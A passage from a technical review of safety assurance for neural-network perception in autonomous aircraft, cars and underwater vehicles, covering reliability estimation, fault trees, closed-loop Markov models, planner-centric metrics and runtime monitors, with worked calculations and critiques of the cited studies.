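2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use. Dong and colleagues do this by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution.
3. Estimate the error rate in each cell, by giving the network random inputs from the cell and comparing its answers with the correct label.
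4. Multiply each cell's frequency by its error rate, add up the products, and carry the uncertainty in both through to the total.

With only two cells, suppose 95% of images are clear, with a 0.1% error rate, and 5% are foggy, with a 10% error rate. The total is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

If 20% of images are foggy, the same network has an error rate of 2.1%.

For the uncertainty, write *f* for a cell's frequency and *e* for its error rate. The variance that the cell contributes is

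E(*e*)² V(*f*) + E(*f*)² V(*e*) + V(*e*) V(*f*),

where E is the estimate and V its variance. Suppose the engineers know both the share of foggy images and the error rate in fog to within a standard deviation of two percentage points. The total of 0.6% then has a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, and a 97.5% upper bound of about 1.0%. More than three quarters of the variance comes from not knowing how often fog occurs, so better weather records would help more than extra foggy test images.

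Keeping frequencies and error rates separate also makes it easy to move the aircraft to another airport, since the engineers can change the frequencies and keep the error rates. But this works only if the cells are fine enough. If the fog at the new airport is thicker, for example, the 10% error rate no longer applies.

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions:

- Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance.
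- The collected data follow the operational profile.
- All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same correct label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs spread evenly within each cell.
- The cells' frequencies and error rates are independent unknowns.
- For image data, where they can test only a sample of cells, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the sampling.

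The second often fails because developers collect balanced training data, with about as many examples of rare objects as of common ones. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data to match expected use.

The fourth seems to me the most worrying. Many cells contain no labelled data, so Dong and colleagues take the network's majority answer in each of those cells as the correct label. If the network mistakes repaired tarmac for the centreline throughout a cell, the majority label is wrong and the cell gets an error rate near zero. They acknowledge the problem and suggest detecting such regions or paying people to label them.

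### What the model found

In the simplest test, a network must sort points on a square into two classes. Dong and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated a misclassification probability of 0.49%, compared with a 1.8% error rate on test data. Their estimate is higher than the 0.30% that equal weighting of the cells would have produced, because the errors cluster near the border between the classes, where inputs are also common.

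Their 97.5% upper bound, 0.4899%, is almost identical to the estimate. Their formula gives this bound only if the number they report as the variance is actually the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

For images, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes:

| Network | Error on test images | Estimated misclassification probability |
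|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| Small photographs, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, the network that did worse on the test images has the lower estimated misclassification probability. This reversal depends on how inputs are assumed to vary within a cell. The estimate includes random changes to every pixel of up to a tenth of the range from black to white. If the camera in service produces less noisy pictures than that, the ordinary test error may be the better guide.

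Adversarial training gave mixed results on two vehicles. On a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and gas tanks, it reduced the detector's mean average precision (a standard score on which 1 is perfect) from 0.92 to 0.85 but improved its estimated reliability. On a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs, it reduced the score from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn that, for the robot, the loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the detector less reliable. They plot the reliability estimates for both vehicles but do not tabulate them.

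The method's results also agreed with those from 100,000 plain random samples on a medical decision model with 11 inputs. This supports the calculation but gives little evidence about whether the assumed profile matches real use.

### Splitting a system target among components

A misclassification probability is useful only if someone has decided how low it must be. The requirement for Pai's sign detector, described earlier, came from a single hazard and a simple voting rule. For a system with many parts, Dong and colleagues derive the requirement by combining two older methods.

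The analysis begins with a hazard and operability study, in which a team of experts applies guide words such as "no value", "wrong value" or "too late" to each data flow in the system. For the underwater vehicle, a wrong value passing from object detection to path planning could cause erratic navigation or a collision. Possible mitigations include acoustic guidance and staying further from objects when uncertain.

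The team then links causes to consequences in a fault tree. Any one of the faults below an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while all the faults below an AND gate must occur. Engineers can calculate the system's failure probability from component failures, or start with a target for the system and divide it among the components.

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle is allowed to lose its safe distance from a pipeline in at most 1 in 10,000 missions. Thruster and navigation faults use up 40% of that allowance, which leaves a probability of 0.00006 per mission for perception. A sonar backup misses 1 in 100 of the objects that the camera misclassifies, so the camera can misclassify an object in at most 0.00006 / 0.01, or 0.6%, of missions. With 20 objects per mission, that is about 0.03% per object.

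The 1 in 100 is the weakest step here, because multiplying at an AND gate usually assumes independent faults. If thin cables are hard for both the camera and the sonar to recognise, the sonar might miss 1 in 10 of the objects that the camera gets wrong. The camera's allowance would then fall to 0.003% per object.

The system's overall safety target is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues would base it on the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but they say the data are lacking. The target can also be split among the components in many ways, so engineers can give the AI component a generous allowance by assuming that everything else is very reliable. Dong and colleagues recommend trying several splits to find a practical one, which is sensible as long as someone also verifies the other components' figures.

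A fault tree built from component failures can also omit the failure that happens, because it has no branch for an interaction that nobody anticipated. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that failures in complex systems often come from unanticipated interactions between components that are all working as specified. They list the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes as examples of such failures, sometimes combined with a component fault.

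### Turning an error table into a model of the closed loop

When a neural network guides a taxiing aircraft, the consequence of a wrong estimate depends on the aircraft's position and heading and on the network's next estimates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models this sequence of estimates and aircraft movements for an experimental Boeing system that uses a 24-layer network called TaxiNet. A fault tree, by contrast, treats a misclassification as an event that either happens or doesn't.

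They divide the taxiway into five strips and the heading into three ranges. They then ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often it reported each position. Here are the results for position, in per cent:

| True position | Reported far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 25.4 | 36.4 | 38.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.4 | 36.8 | 62.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Centre | 0 | 1.0 | 84.2 | 14.8 | 0 |
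| Right | 0 | 0.1 | 33.9 | 65.8 | 0.2 |
| Far right | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 40.4 | 35.6 |

Developers routinely make such a table, called a confusion matrix. A second matrix covers heading. The two matrices replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. At each step the model draws a reported position and heading from the matrices, the controller steers left, right or straight on, and the aircraft moves to its next state. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway by moving more than 8 m from the centreline, or turns more than 35 degrees.

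Păsăreanu and colleagues plot these probabilities, which can also be calculated from the published code. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. There is a 27% chance that perception errors make the controller turn right, which puts the aircraft right of centre and pointing right. There is then a 20% chance that it steers straight on and reaches the far right, and a 17% chance that it does so again and leaves the taxiway. The probability of this sequence is the product of the three, 0.9%.

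That path accounts for nearly all the runs that leave the taxiway within three steps. The chance of turning too far in those three steps is 1.7%. The combined risk settles at about 2.3% per step, so just under half of 29-step taxis would end in one failure or the other. These figures come from a crude model of an experimental system and don't predict how often a real aircraft would fail, but they show how to get a failure probability for the system from a position accuracy of 62% and a heading accuracy of 70%.

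Păsăreanu and colleagues also add a check on the network's internal values, meant to detect images that the network will misjudge. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops the aircraft after ten failed checks in a row. About 82% of images pass. On those, position accuracy is 66% and heading accuracy is 76%, only slightly better than before. Yet the same three-step calculation now gives 0.4% for leaving the taxiway and 0.8% for turning too far, less than half the earlier figures. A modest gain in accuracy has a large effect here because a failure requires several errors in a row.

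The model draws each report independently, so it has the problem described at the start of this section. If low sun causes the first wrong turn, the sun will probably still be low at the next step, and the path off the taxiway then has a probability above 0.9%. The retries have the same problem. Ten failed checks in a row would have a probability of about 3 in 100 million if the checks were independent, but a second picture taken a moment later will look much like the first.

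One remedy is to include the lighting condition in the model's state and measure a separate confusion matrix for each condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) defines its chain over pairs of true and estimated states, so one wrong estimate can make another more likely. It also defines a more conservative model, in which an adversary chooses among the transitions the model leaves open.

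The zeros in the table are also uncertain. The network never reported "right" in the 398 images of an aircraft on the far left, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.75% (by the rule of 3/*n*). Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but leave out any transition they never observed. They also could not extend the calculation beyond a horizon of four within two hours. They write that the network does not confuse left with right, although their table contains eight such errors.

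### Scores that weigh errors by their effect on planning

Modeling the closed loop takes work, and developers who only want to compare two detectors usually rely on a score. Standard scores weight all errors of a given type roughly equally, so falsely detecting a car directly ahead affects the score about as much as falsely detecting one 30 m behind.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, score a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan. They trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive over the next four seconds, given the objects around it. They run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the two predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

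Σ *P*(*x*) ln[*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)],

where *P* is the distribution of positions planned with the true objects, and *Q* the one planned with the detected objects. A perfect detector scores zero.

Suppose for simplicity that the planner can only stop or drive on. With a pedestrian ahead, it gives stopping a 90% probability. If the detector misses the pedestrian, this falls to 10%, and the score is 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind the vehicle, and the probability of driving on changes from 90% to 89%, the score is 0.0005. A simple count of missed objects would be one in both cases.

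Philion and colleagues tested the score on recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. It penalised missing near or fast vehicles more heavily, without being programmed to. They also generated scenes in which their score and standard ones disagreed, and people agreed with theirs 79% of the time. When they added random errors to the true objects, however, their score closely tracked the dataset's standard score. The choice of score therefore seems to matter most when errors are concentrated on either important or unimportant objects.

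The human study shows that the score matches people's judgement, but it doesn't show that the score predicts crashes. The score also measures only how much the plan changes, not whether the change is harmful. In the simplified example, a phantom pedestrian that raises the probability of stopping from 10% to 90% also scores 1.76, even though braking unnecessarily is usually less dangerous than hitting someone.

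*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that different planners can give the same detections different scores, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner. It adds that engineers must verify the planner first.

Other researchers weight objects directly by how much they matter to safety. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes a "Critical Average Precision" for ranking detectors. *EPSM* (2025) combines a safety score for detected objects with one for detected lanes, but states that the result can't guarantee the vehicle's safety.

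### Guard the component or assure it?

Each of these methods assesses how much the AI component can support a safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it should support as little of the claim as possible, because very high assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how a component works, which is infeasible for a trained network, and testing can't make up for this. They therefore propose surrounding the component with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered, that monitor its behaviour and take over when necessary. They call this the dependability perspective, and contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to assure the component itself through training, analysis and testing.

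How much a guard reduces the failure rate depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the network. Suppose the taxiing network would steer the aircraft off the runway in 1 run in 1,000, and a guard misses 1 in 1,000 failures. If the guard's misses are independent of what caused the network to fail, the combined failure rate is 1 in a million. But if 5% of the network's failures come from glare that also blinds the guard, the combined rate is at least 1 in 20,000.

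The guard's miss rate is hard to establish by testing. To show with 95% confidence that the guard misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 network failures, engineers must see it catch about 3,000 failures without a miss. If the network fails once in 1,000 runs, collecting that many failures takes about 3 million runs, as many as it would take to test the whole aircraft directly. Engineers can inject artificial failures to save time, but these may not resemble real ones. The main benefit of a guard therefore comes from making it simple enough to verify by other means, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

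A guard has to be able to detect the hazard. A guard for the taxiing aircraft could do this without machine learning, by comparing the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the runway and braking if the aircraft strays. But a car's guard can't use a map to detect a pedestrian stepping in front of the car. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards in such systems may themselves need learned perception. They propose layers of guards, each checked by a simpler or different system, with conventionally engineered guards in the last layer. They also accept that both perspectives have merit.

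Dong and colleagues are closer to the other end, since they estimate the network's own reliability and use it in the safety argument. But they also say it is unwise to study safety without considering the whole system, and their underwater vehicle has acoustic guidance as a mitigation.

The component is worth measuring even when it has a guard. Other things being equal, halving the number of network failures also halves the number that get past the guard. A guard that intervenes too often can also make the machine useless. In the taxiing study, the network reported the right position for nearly half of the images that the check rejected.

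I would base most of the assurance case for the taxiing aircraft on the guard, because it enforces a simple limit and can sense the aircraft's position without the camera. A car in traffic may have no such guard, and its assurance case would then have to rely on evidence about learned perception, however incomplete.

### When one learned policy maps sensors to actions

Most of these methods need a separate perception output, such as an offset or a list of objects. A fully end-to-end policy turns camera images straight into a planned path or steering commands, so its developers can't make a confusion matrix for position estimates or assign its perception a share of a fault tree's failure allowance.

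Assessors can divide an AI component's inputs by condition and measure how often it acts unsafely in each. They need to define an unsafe action first, because there may be no single correct action to compare against. For example, a car behind a parked van can safely wait or pull out. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that open-loop scores often penalise a valid alternative to what the recorded driver did.

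Developers can also score the planned path, but these scores need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which a simple network with no view of the road used only the car's own speed and acceleration, yet came close enough to the recorded paths to achieve leading scores on a driving dataset. They also cite a Waymo study in which open-loop error was regularly related to closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across different designs. A developer might therefore use such scores to track successive versions of one policy, but should be wary of using them to compare unrelated policies.

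In a comparison of eight driving models, progress along the route predicted the closed-loop driving score better than any other individual measure, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation for avoiding collisions was only 0.45. All eight models avoided at-fault collisions in at least 97.8% of the open-loop tests, which left little difference to compare, and the driving score itself rewards completing the route, so the lower correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less.

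The most direct evidence of safety is how the whole policy behaves in closed loop. Evaluators can measure failure probabilities, safety margins and coverage of operating conditions without looking inside the policy. Of the 15 driving models that Wang and colleagues list, the best completed 71.4% of its simulated routes without an infraction. The other 28.6% is not the probability of failure in deployment, because the benchmark consists of short routes with 44 kinds of interactive situation.

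## Can a number computed during operation measure assurance?

A failure probability calculated before deployment is an average over the operational profile. Suppose the taxiing aircraft breaks its 2 m limit in 1 in 10,000 runs in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog, and fog affects 1% of runs. The average is about 2 in 10,000. In fog, the risk is about 50 times that, even if every figure in the assurance case is correct.

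The figures can also become wrong, for example if a mechanic knocks the camera out of alignment. Similarly, a proof can stop applying when conditions change. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) describes an underwater vehicle that must follow a pipeline without hitting obstacles. A proof of its safety assumes that errors in its sonar readings stay within a limit and that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled. Murky water can violate the first assumption and a strong current can violate the second, and the vehicle might hit an obstacle despite the proof.

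A runtime metric is a measure of assurance that the machine recalculates from its sensor readings as it operates. If the number falls, the machine can slow down, stop or switch to a backup. But the machine has no access to ground truth, so the number is an estimate, and the software that computes it also needs checking.

### A runtime model of the taxiing aircraft

Asaadi and colleagues built a dynamic Bayesian network for the taxiing aircraft. This is a model of how uncertain quantities influence each other from one moment to the next. It has five:

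| Quantity | Values in the model | Observed during taxiing? |
|---|---|---|
| True cross-track error | Nine intervals: seven within the 2 m limit and one beyond it on each side | No |
| Camera network's estimate of cross-track error | Six intervals | Yes |
| Camera network's estimate of heading error | Three intervals, divided at −3 and 3 degrees | Yes |
| Outlier flag | Whether the image looks unlike the training data | Yes |
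| Camera image | Pixel brightness | Yes |

At each step, the model predicts the aircraft's position from its probable position a moment ago and the estimates the controller was using to steer. It then updates the prediction with the new image, using 280 decision trees trained to link images to true positions. Asaadi and colleagues fitted these parts to simulated data, including about 37,000 images. The model gives a probability for each of the nine intervals, and the sum of the middle seven is the system-level measure, Pr(|CTE| < 2 m).

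A simplified calculation shows how the update works. Suppose there is a 5% probability that the aircraft is outside the limit, and the next image is ten times as likely to come from an aircraft outside it as from one inside. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being outside rises to

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) = 0.34.

The model also forecasts about two seconds ahead, in six steps of 0.33 s. Asaadi and colleagues based this horizon on how long the aircraft would take to run off the side of the runway after passing the 2 m limit. The forecast becomes less certain with each step because no new images arrive to correct it. If 3% of the probability inside the limit moved outside at each step and none returned, a 5% probability of being outside would grow to 21% after six steps.

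Assurance is lost once the probability of exceeding 2 m reaches 0.3. The software uses such thresholds to command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. The industrial partner chose 0.3 by engineering judgement, as a compromise between avoiding overruns and not stopping too often. If the probabilities are accurate, this threshold implies that a missed violation is only 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary stop (0.7 / 0.3). That may be reasonable for a 2 m warning, since most violations need not end in an overrun, but the same threshold would be far too lenient for the risk of leaving the runway.

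The threshold would also let the aircraft continue when the model provides no information about where it is. The model falls back on a uniform distribution when the readings are unlike the data used to build it, which Asaadi and colleagues consider an advantage. If all nine intervals are equally likely, the probability of being outside the limit is 2/9, or 0.22, which is below the threshold of 0.3. A separate rule that stops the aircraft when the distribution is too spread out would fix this.

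### How well the model caught violations

Asaadi and colleagues tested the model in simulated conditions that neither it nor the camera network had seen. They compared its verdicts with those from the camera network's estimate alone, which indicates a violation when it reaches 2 m. Sensitivity here is the share of safe moments classified as safe, and specificity is the share of real violations caught. These are the results for five test environments:

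| Camera network's training data | Test environment | Network's estimate: sensitivity | Network's estimate: specificity | Model: sensitivity | Model: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear at 07:30am | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear at 10:15am | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast at 07:30am | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
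| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast at 12:15pm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear at 11:45am | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

In "Overcast at 12:15pm", the camera network's estimate almost always put the aircraft inside the limit, so it detected only 1% of violations. The model detected 99% but also raised false alarms in 20% of safe moments. With a check every 0.33 s, that is about 36 false alarms a minute. The 2% false alarm rate at 11:45am would still produce nearly four a minute, though they would probably come in clusters.

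The comparison somewhat favours the model, which raises an alarm at a 30% chance of a violation, while the network's estimate has to reach the full 2 m. Lowering the network's threshold to 1.5 m would catch more violations but also cause more false alarms. The difference in thresholds can't explain the first three rows, however, where the model did better on both measures.

The ground truth came from the same flight simulator as the training data, so the test provides little evidence about real cameras and runways. The table also omits how many violations each rate is based on. If a perfect specificity came from 30 violations, the model could still miss up to about 10% of violations in general.

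Accurate yes-or-no predictions do not show that a model's probabilities are calibrated. For example, a model might give a 31% probability of a violation whenever the aircraft is outside the limit and 29% whenever it is inside. With a threshold of 30%, its sensitivity and specificity would both be perfect, but its probabilities would be badly wrong.

### Predicting the camera network's error

In their earlier component-level study, Asaadi and colleagues did compare predicted uncertainty with actual errors. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs give similar results and predicts both a value and a standard deviation. It took the features that the camera network had extracted from each image and predicted the network's error in estimating cross-track error.

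For example, if the predicted error is 0.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the probability that the true error is under 0.5 m in either direction is about 83%.

The camera network had been trained on images of clear noons. Asaadi and colleagues ran it on 5,600 images of clear and overcast noons, trained the Gaussian process on 600 of them, and tested it on the rest. In the test, 68% of errors fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted value and 91% within two, compared with the 68% and 95% expected for a normal distribution. Asaadi and colleagues call this reasonably accurate. It is accurate for typical errors, but errors fell outside two standard deviations nearly twice as often as expected, and large errors are the most likely to endanger the aircraft.

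The average also obscured poor results in part of one sequence of about 1,200 images. The Gaussian process was very uncertain about roughly the first 350, and some errors fell outside even its wide two-standard-deviation band. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that its training data included too few similar images. They conclude that neither the Gaussian process nor the camera network could be trusted on that part of the sequence.

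Predicted uncertainty was also noticeably higher for foggy noons and clear evenings, neither of which was in the training data. The aircraft could therefore treat an unusual rise in uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. But the Gaussian process receives only the features the camera network extracts. If repaired tarmac and a painted centreline produce similar features, the prediction will be confident and wrong. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that very different images could have similar features.

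### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives error limits without assuming a normal distribution. Suppose engineers have 99 calibration images not used in training and know the camera network's error on each. Ignoring sign, the 95th smallest error is 0.6 m. For the next image, they report the network's estimate plus or minus 0.6 m. This range contains the true value with at least 95% probability.

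If the new image is drawn in the same way as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This requires the 100 images to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution meet this requirement, but it fails if the calibration images were taken on clear days and the new image was taken in fog.

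The 95% is also an average over all images. If 4% of images are foggy, the range could contain the true value for 98% of clear images and only 23% of foggy ones, and the average would still be 95%.

The same ranking can help detect unfamiliar inputs. Engineers give each image a strangeness score, and the p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images that score at least as high. A single p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar, because 1 in 100 ordinary images has a p-value that low. Several in quick succession are stronger evidence.

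A martingale test accumulates this evidence like a gambler's stake. The stake starts at 1, and each p-value *p* multiplies it by

ε*p*^(ε − 1),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.64 reduces the stake to 0.625 of its value, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. For ordinary images the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. If the p-values are independent, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would take it from 1 to 125.

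Successive camera images break this guarantee. Suppose an ordinary image is slightly unusual, with a p-value of 0.04, and the next nine look almost the same. Each of the ten images multiplies the stake by 2.5, so at ten images a second, the stake grows to more than 9,500 times its starting value in one second.

Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes two ways around this. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network produces several different reconstructions of the current image, and each gets a p-value based on how much it differs from the original. The second applies the test to a short sliding window of recent images, assuming that they differ mainly by random noise.

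Neither approach fully restores the guarantee. All the reconstructions come from one image, so if that image is ordinary but hard to reconstruct, their p-values will probably all be small. For the sliding window, Koutsoukos acknowledges that the p-values may not be independent. The alarm thresholds therefore have to come from test data, and the 1-in-100 limit no longer applies.

One test used Boeing's airport images, with aircraft and ground vehicles as the familiar classes and people as the unfamiliar one. The area under the curve was about 0.85, so a random unfamiliar image received a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one about 85% of the time. The score is useful as a warning but too weak to be the only protection for people on a runway.

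Strangeness is also different from danger. A new billboard beside the runway may look strange but be harmless, while a familiar-looking strip of tarmac may cause an error in the camera network's output. Koutsoukos reduces false alarms by giving more weight to the parts of the image that affect the network's output, but this could also make the test miss an unfamiliar hazard that doesn't affect the output.

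### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A monitor's output is easier to connect to safety if it concerns an assumption in a safety proof. If the assumptions are enough to guarantee safety, the probability that they all hold is a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe. It is only a lower bound because the system can remain safe when an assumption fails.

Ruchkin and colleagues list six assumptions for the underwater vehicle, not all of which matter all the time. One is that the obstacle detector never misses an obstacle, which matters only until the detector reports one. After that, the reported distance must be accurate. They write such relationships as a logical formula and leave out irrelevant assumptions, because including them would make the bound too low.

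*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) tested ways of combining the monitors' confidence values. As with claims in an assurance argument, the product of the values is correct if they are accurate and the assumptions are independent, while an average can hide low confidence in one of the assumptions.

But even the product can be too optimistic. Ruchkin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true probability. For perfectly calibrated monitors, this bound is the square of the product, so a product of 0.5 guarantees a probability of only 0.25. They warn against assuming that low values of the product are conservative.

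The experiments used two simulated machines with neural network controllers: a car that must build up enough speed to climb a hill, and an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. For each machine, one monitor checks whether the proof holds from the machine's state, and another checks whether its behaviour matches the model. The table shows how well the methods' results predicted actual safety. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Ranking is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

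| Monitor | Car: calibration error | Car: ranking | Underwater vehicle: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Behaviour only | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.74 | 0.188 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.328 | 0.76 | 0.140 | 0.92 |

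Every combination ranked outcomes better than either monitor alone, but the calibration results were mixed. The Bayesian combination had the best ranking for the underwater vehicle but the worst calibration of all for the car. A monitor can therefore rank moments well by how dangerous they are and still give misleading probabilities. Even the smallest calibration error, about eight percentage points, is far too large to support a statement such as "99.9% likely to be safe".

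Ruchkin and colleagues also recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. Before recalibration, the product overstated safety by up to about 18 percentage points in its worst group of predictions, for both machines. Afterwards, it understated safety in every group for the underwater vehicle, but the car's worst overstatement barely changed. The car's behaviour monitor had become more cautious on average, but less cautious when its confidence was 90% or more, the range most likely to lead an operator to continue.

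### Runtime estimates of collision risk

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates the rate of accidents directly. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, which links threats to a hazardous event and that event to its consequences, with barriers between them. In the paper's simulated car, a threat is a pedestrian crossing the road or another vehicle in the car's path. The first barrier is the learned controller, which should slow the car. If it fails, the car approaches too fast, and the second barrier is radar-based automatic emergency braking.

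The collision rate is the threat rate multiplied by the probability that each barrier fails in the current conditions. Suppose there are two threats a minute, the controller fails to slow down for 10% of them, and emergency braking fails in 20% of the remaining cases. The rate λ is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.04 collisions a minute. The probability of a collision within *t* minutes is

1 − e^(−λ*t*),

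which is 3.9% for one minute. If dirt on a camera raises the controller's failure probability to 50%, the result rises to 18%.

To estimate these failure probabilities, Hartsell and colleagues ran simulations with one type of threat at a time and recorded how often each barrier failed under different conditions. After *k* failures in *n* trials, their estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so 30 trials without a failure give about 3% rather than zero. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) stores such estimates in lookup tables for use during operation.

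Hartsell and colleagues compared estimated and actual collisions in 608 simulated runs. The two were strongly correlated, though the method tended to overestimate when the estimated rate was above one collision a minute. They also compared the method with a constant estimate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the actual average for these runs. This was a demanding baseline because nobody would have known that average in advance.

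They report a "likelihood ratio of 30.9" in favour of the runtime estimate, but 30.9 is the difference between two log-likelihoods, −709.8 and −740.7. The ratio itself is about 26 trillion. Over 608 runs, the runtime estimate made each outcome about 5% more probable on average. This is very strong evidence that the estimate is better than a constant, but the improvement per run is modest.

A few of the test scenes seem to have been used to estimate the barrier probabilities too, so the test data were not entirely new. The car also crashed nearly once a minute, so the results can't show whether the method would work for a car that crashes once in a million miles.

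The risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that feed it are much slower and lengthen each control cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 2.7 m in the extra time. A runtime metric can therefore make a system less safe if the controller has to wait for it.

### Testing a runtime probability

A runtime probability is calibrated if the property holds about 90% of the time when the stated probability is 0.9. Engineers can test this for the taxiing aircraft by simulating many runs, recording the stated probability at one random moment in each, and checking whether the aircraft stayed within 2 m for the next two seconds.

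The monitor must not control the aircraft during this test. If it stopped the aircraft whenever the forecast was unfavorable, nobody would find out whether the forecast was right. Taking only one forecast per run avoids counting hundreds of nearly identical moments as separate evidence.

Here are invented results from 1,000 runs:

| Average stated probability of staying within 2 m | Runs | Stayed within 2 m | Observed frequency | Gap |
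|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 276 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 490 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The calibration error weights each gap by its number of runs:

(50 × 0.10 + 150 × 0.10 + 300 × 0.03 + 500 × 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.034.

The stated probability is too high in every row, though the gaps look small. In the last row, the gap of 0.01 means violations happened twice as often as forecast, 2% of the time instead of 1%. That row matters most because it covers the moments when the aircraft would continue at full speed. Ten violations are too few to measure the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%.

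Checking a stated probability of 0.9999 takes about 30,000 such forecasts without a violation (by the rule of 3/*n*), so runtime metrics don't remove the difficulty of demonstrating very low failure rates.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. If the aircraft stays within the limit 95% of the time, a model that always gives 0.95 has no calibration error, but it never warns of a violation. The Brier score, which Ruchkin and colleagues also report, penalises such a model. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the property held and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better.

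Suppose four forecasts are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95, and the aircraft breaks the limit only after the third. The score is

(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.05²) / 4 = 0.103.

A constant forecast of 0.75, the actual success rate in these four cases, would score 0.188. The varying forecasts score better because the lowest one came before the violation.

The Brier score is less useful for rare failures. If 1 forecast in 1,000 precedes a violation, always forecasting a 0.999 probability of safety scores 0.000999, and always forecasting 1 scores 0.001. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the two clearly because a single violation after a forecast of 1 makes it infinite.

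All these scores depend on the test conditions. Ruchkin and colleagues tuned their monitors on a random half of the data and tested them on the other half. This shows how well a monitor works in a familiar mixture of conditions, but not how it would behave in new ones, and new conditions are much of the reason for having a monitor. Asaadi and colleagues went further by testing at times of day and in weather that were new to their model.

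A stricter test holds out whole conditions, which engineers should choose before building the model. They could fit the model to data without fog and test it in fog, then do the same for dusk, worn paint and an unfamiliar runway, with a separate calibration table for each. The model passes if its probabilities stay accurate, or if they fall far enough to stop the aircraft, which is inconvenient but safe.

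The strength of the evidence depends on the number of conditions tested, not the number of images. If engineers pick ten conditions at random from a long list and the model passes in all ten, then at 95% confidence it could still fail in up to 26% of the conditions on the list.

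## Does a simulated metric match the real system, and can real tests correct it?

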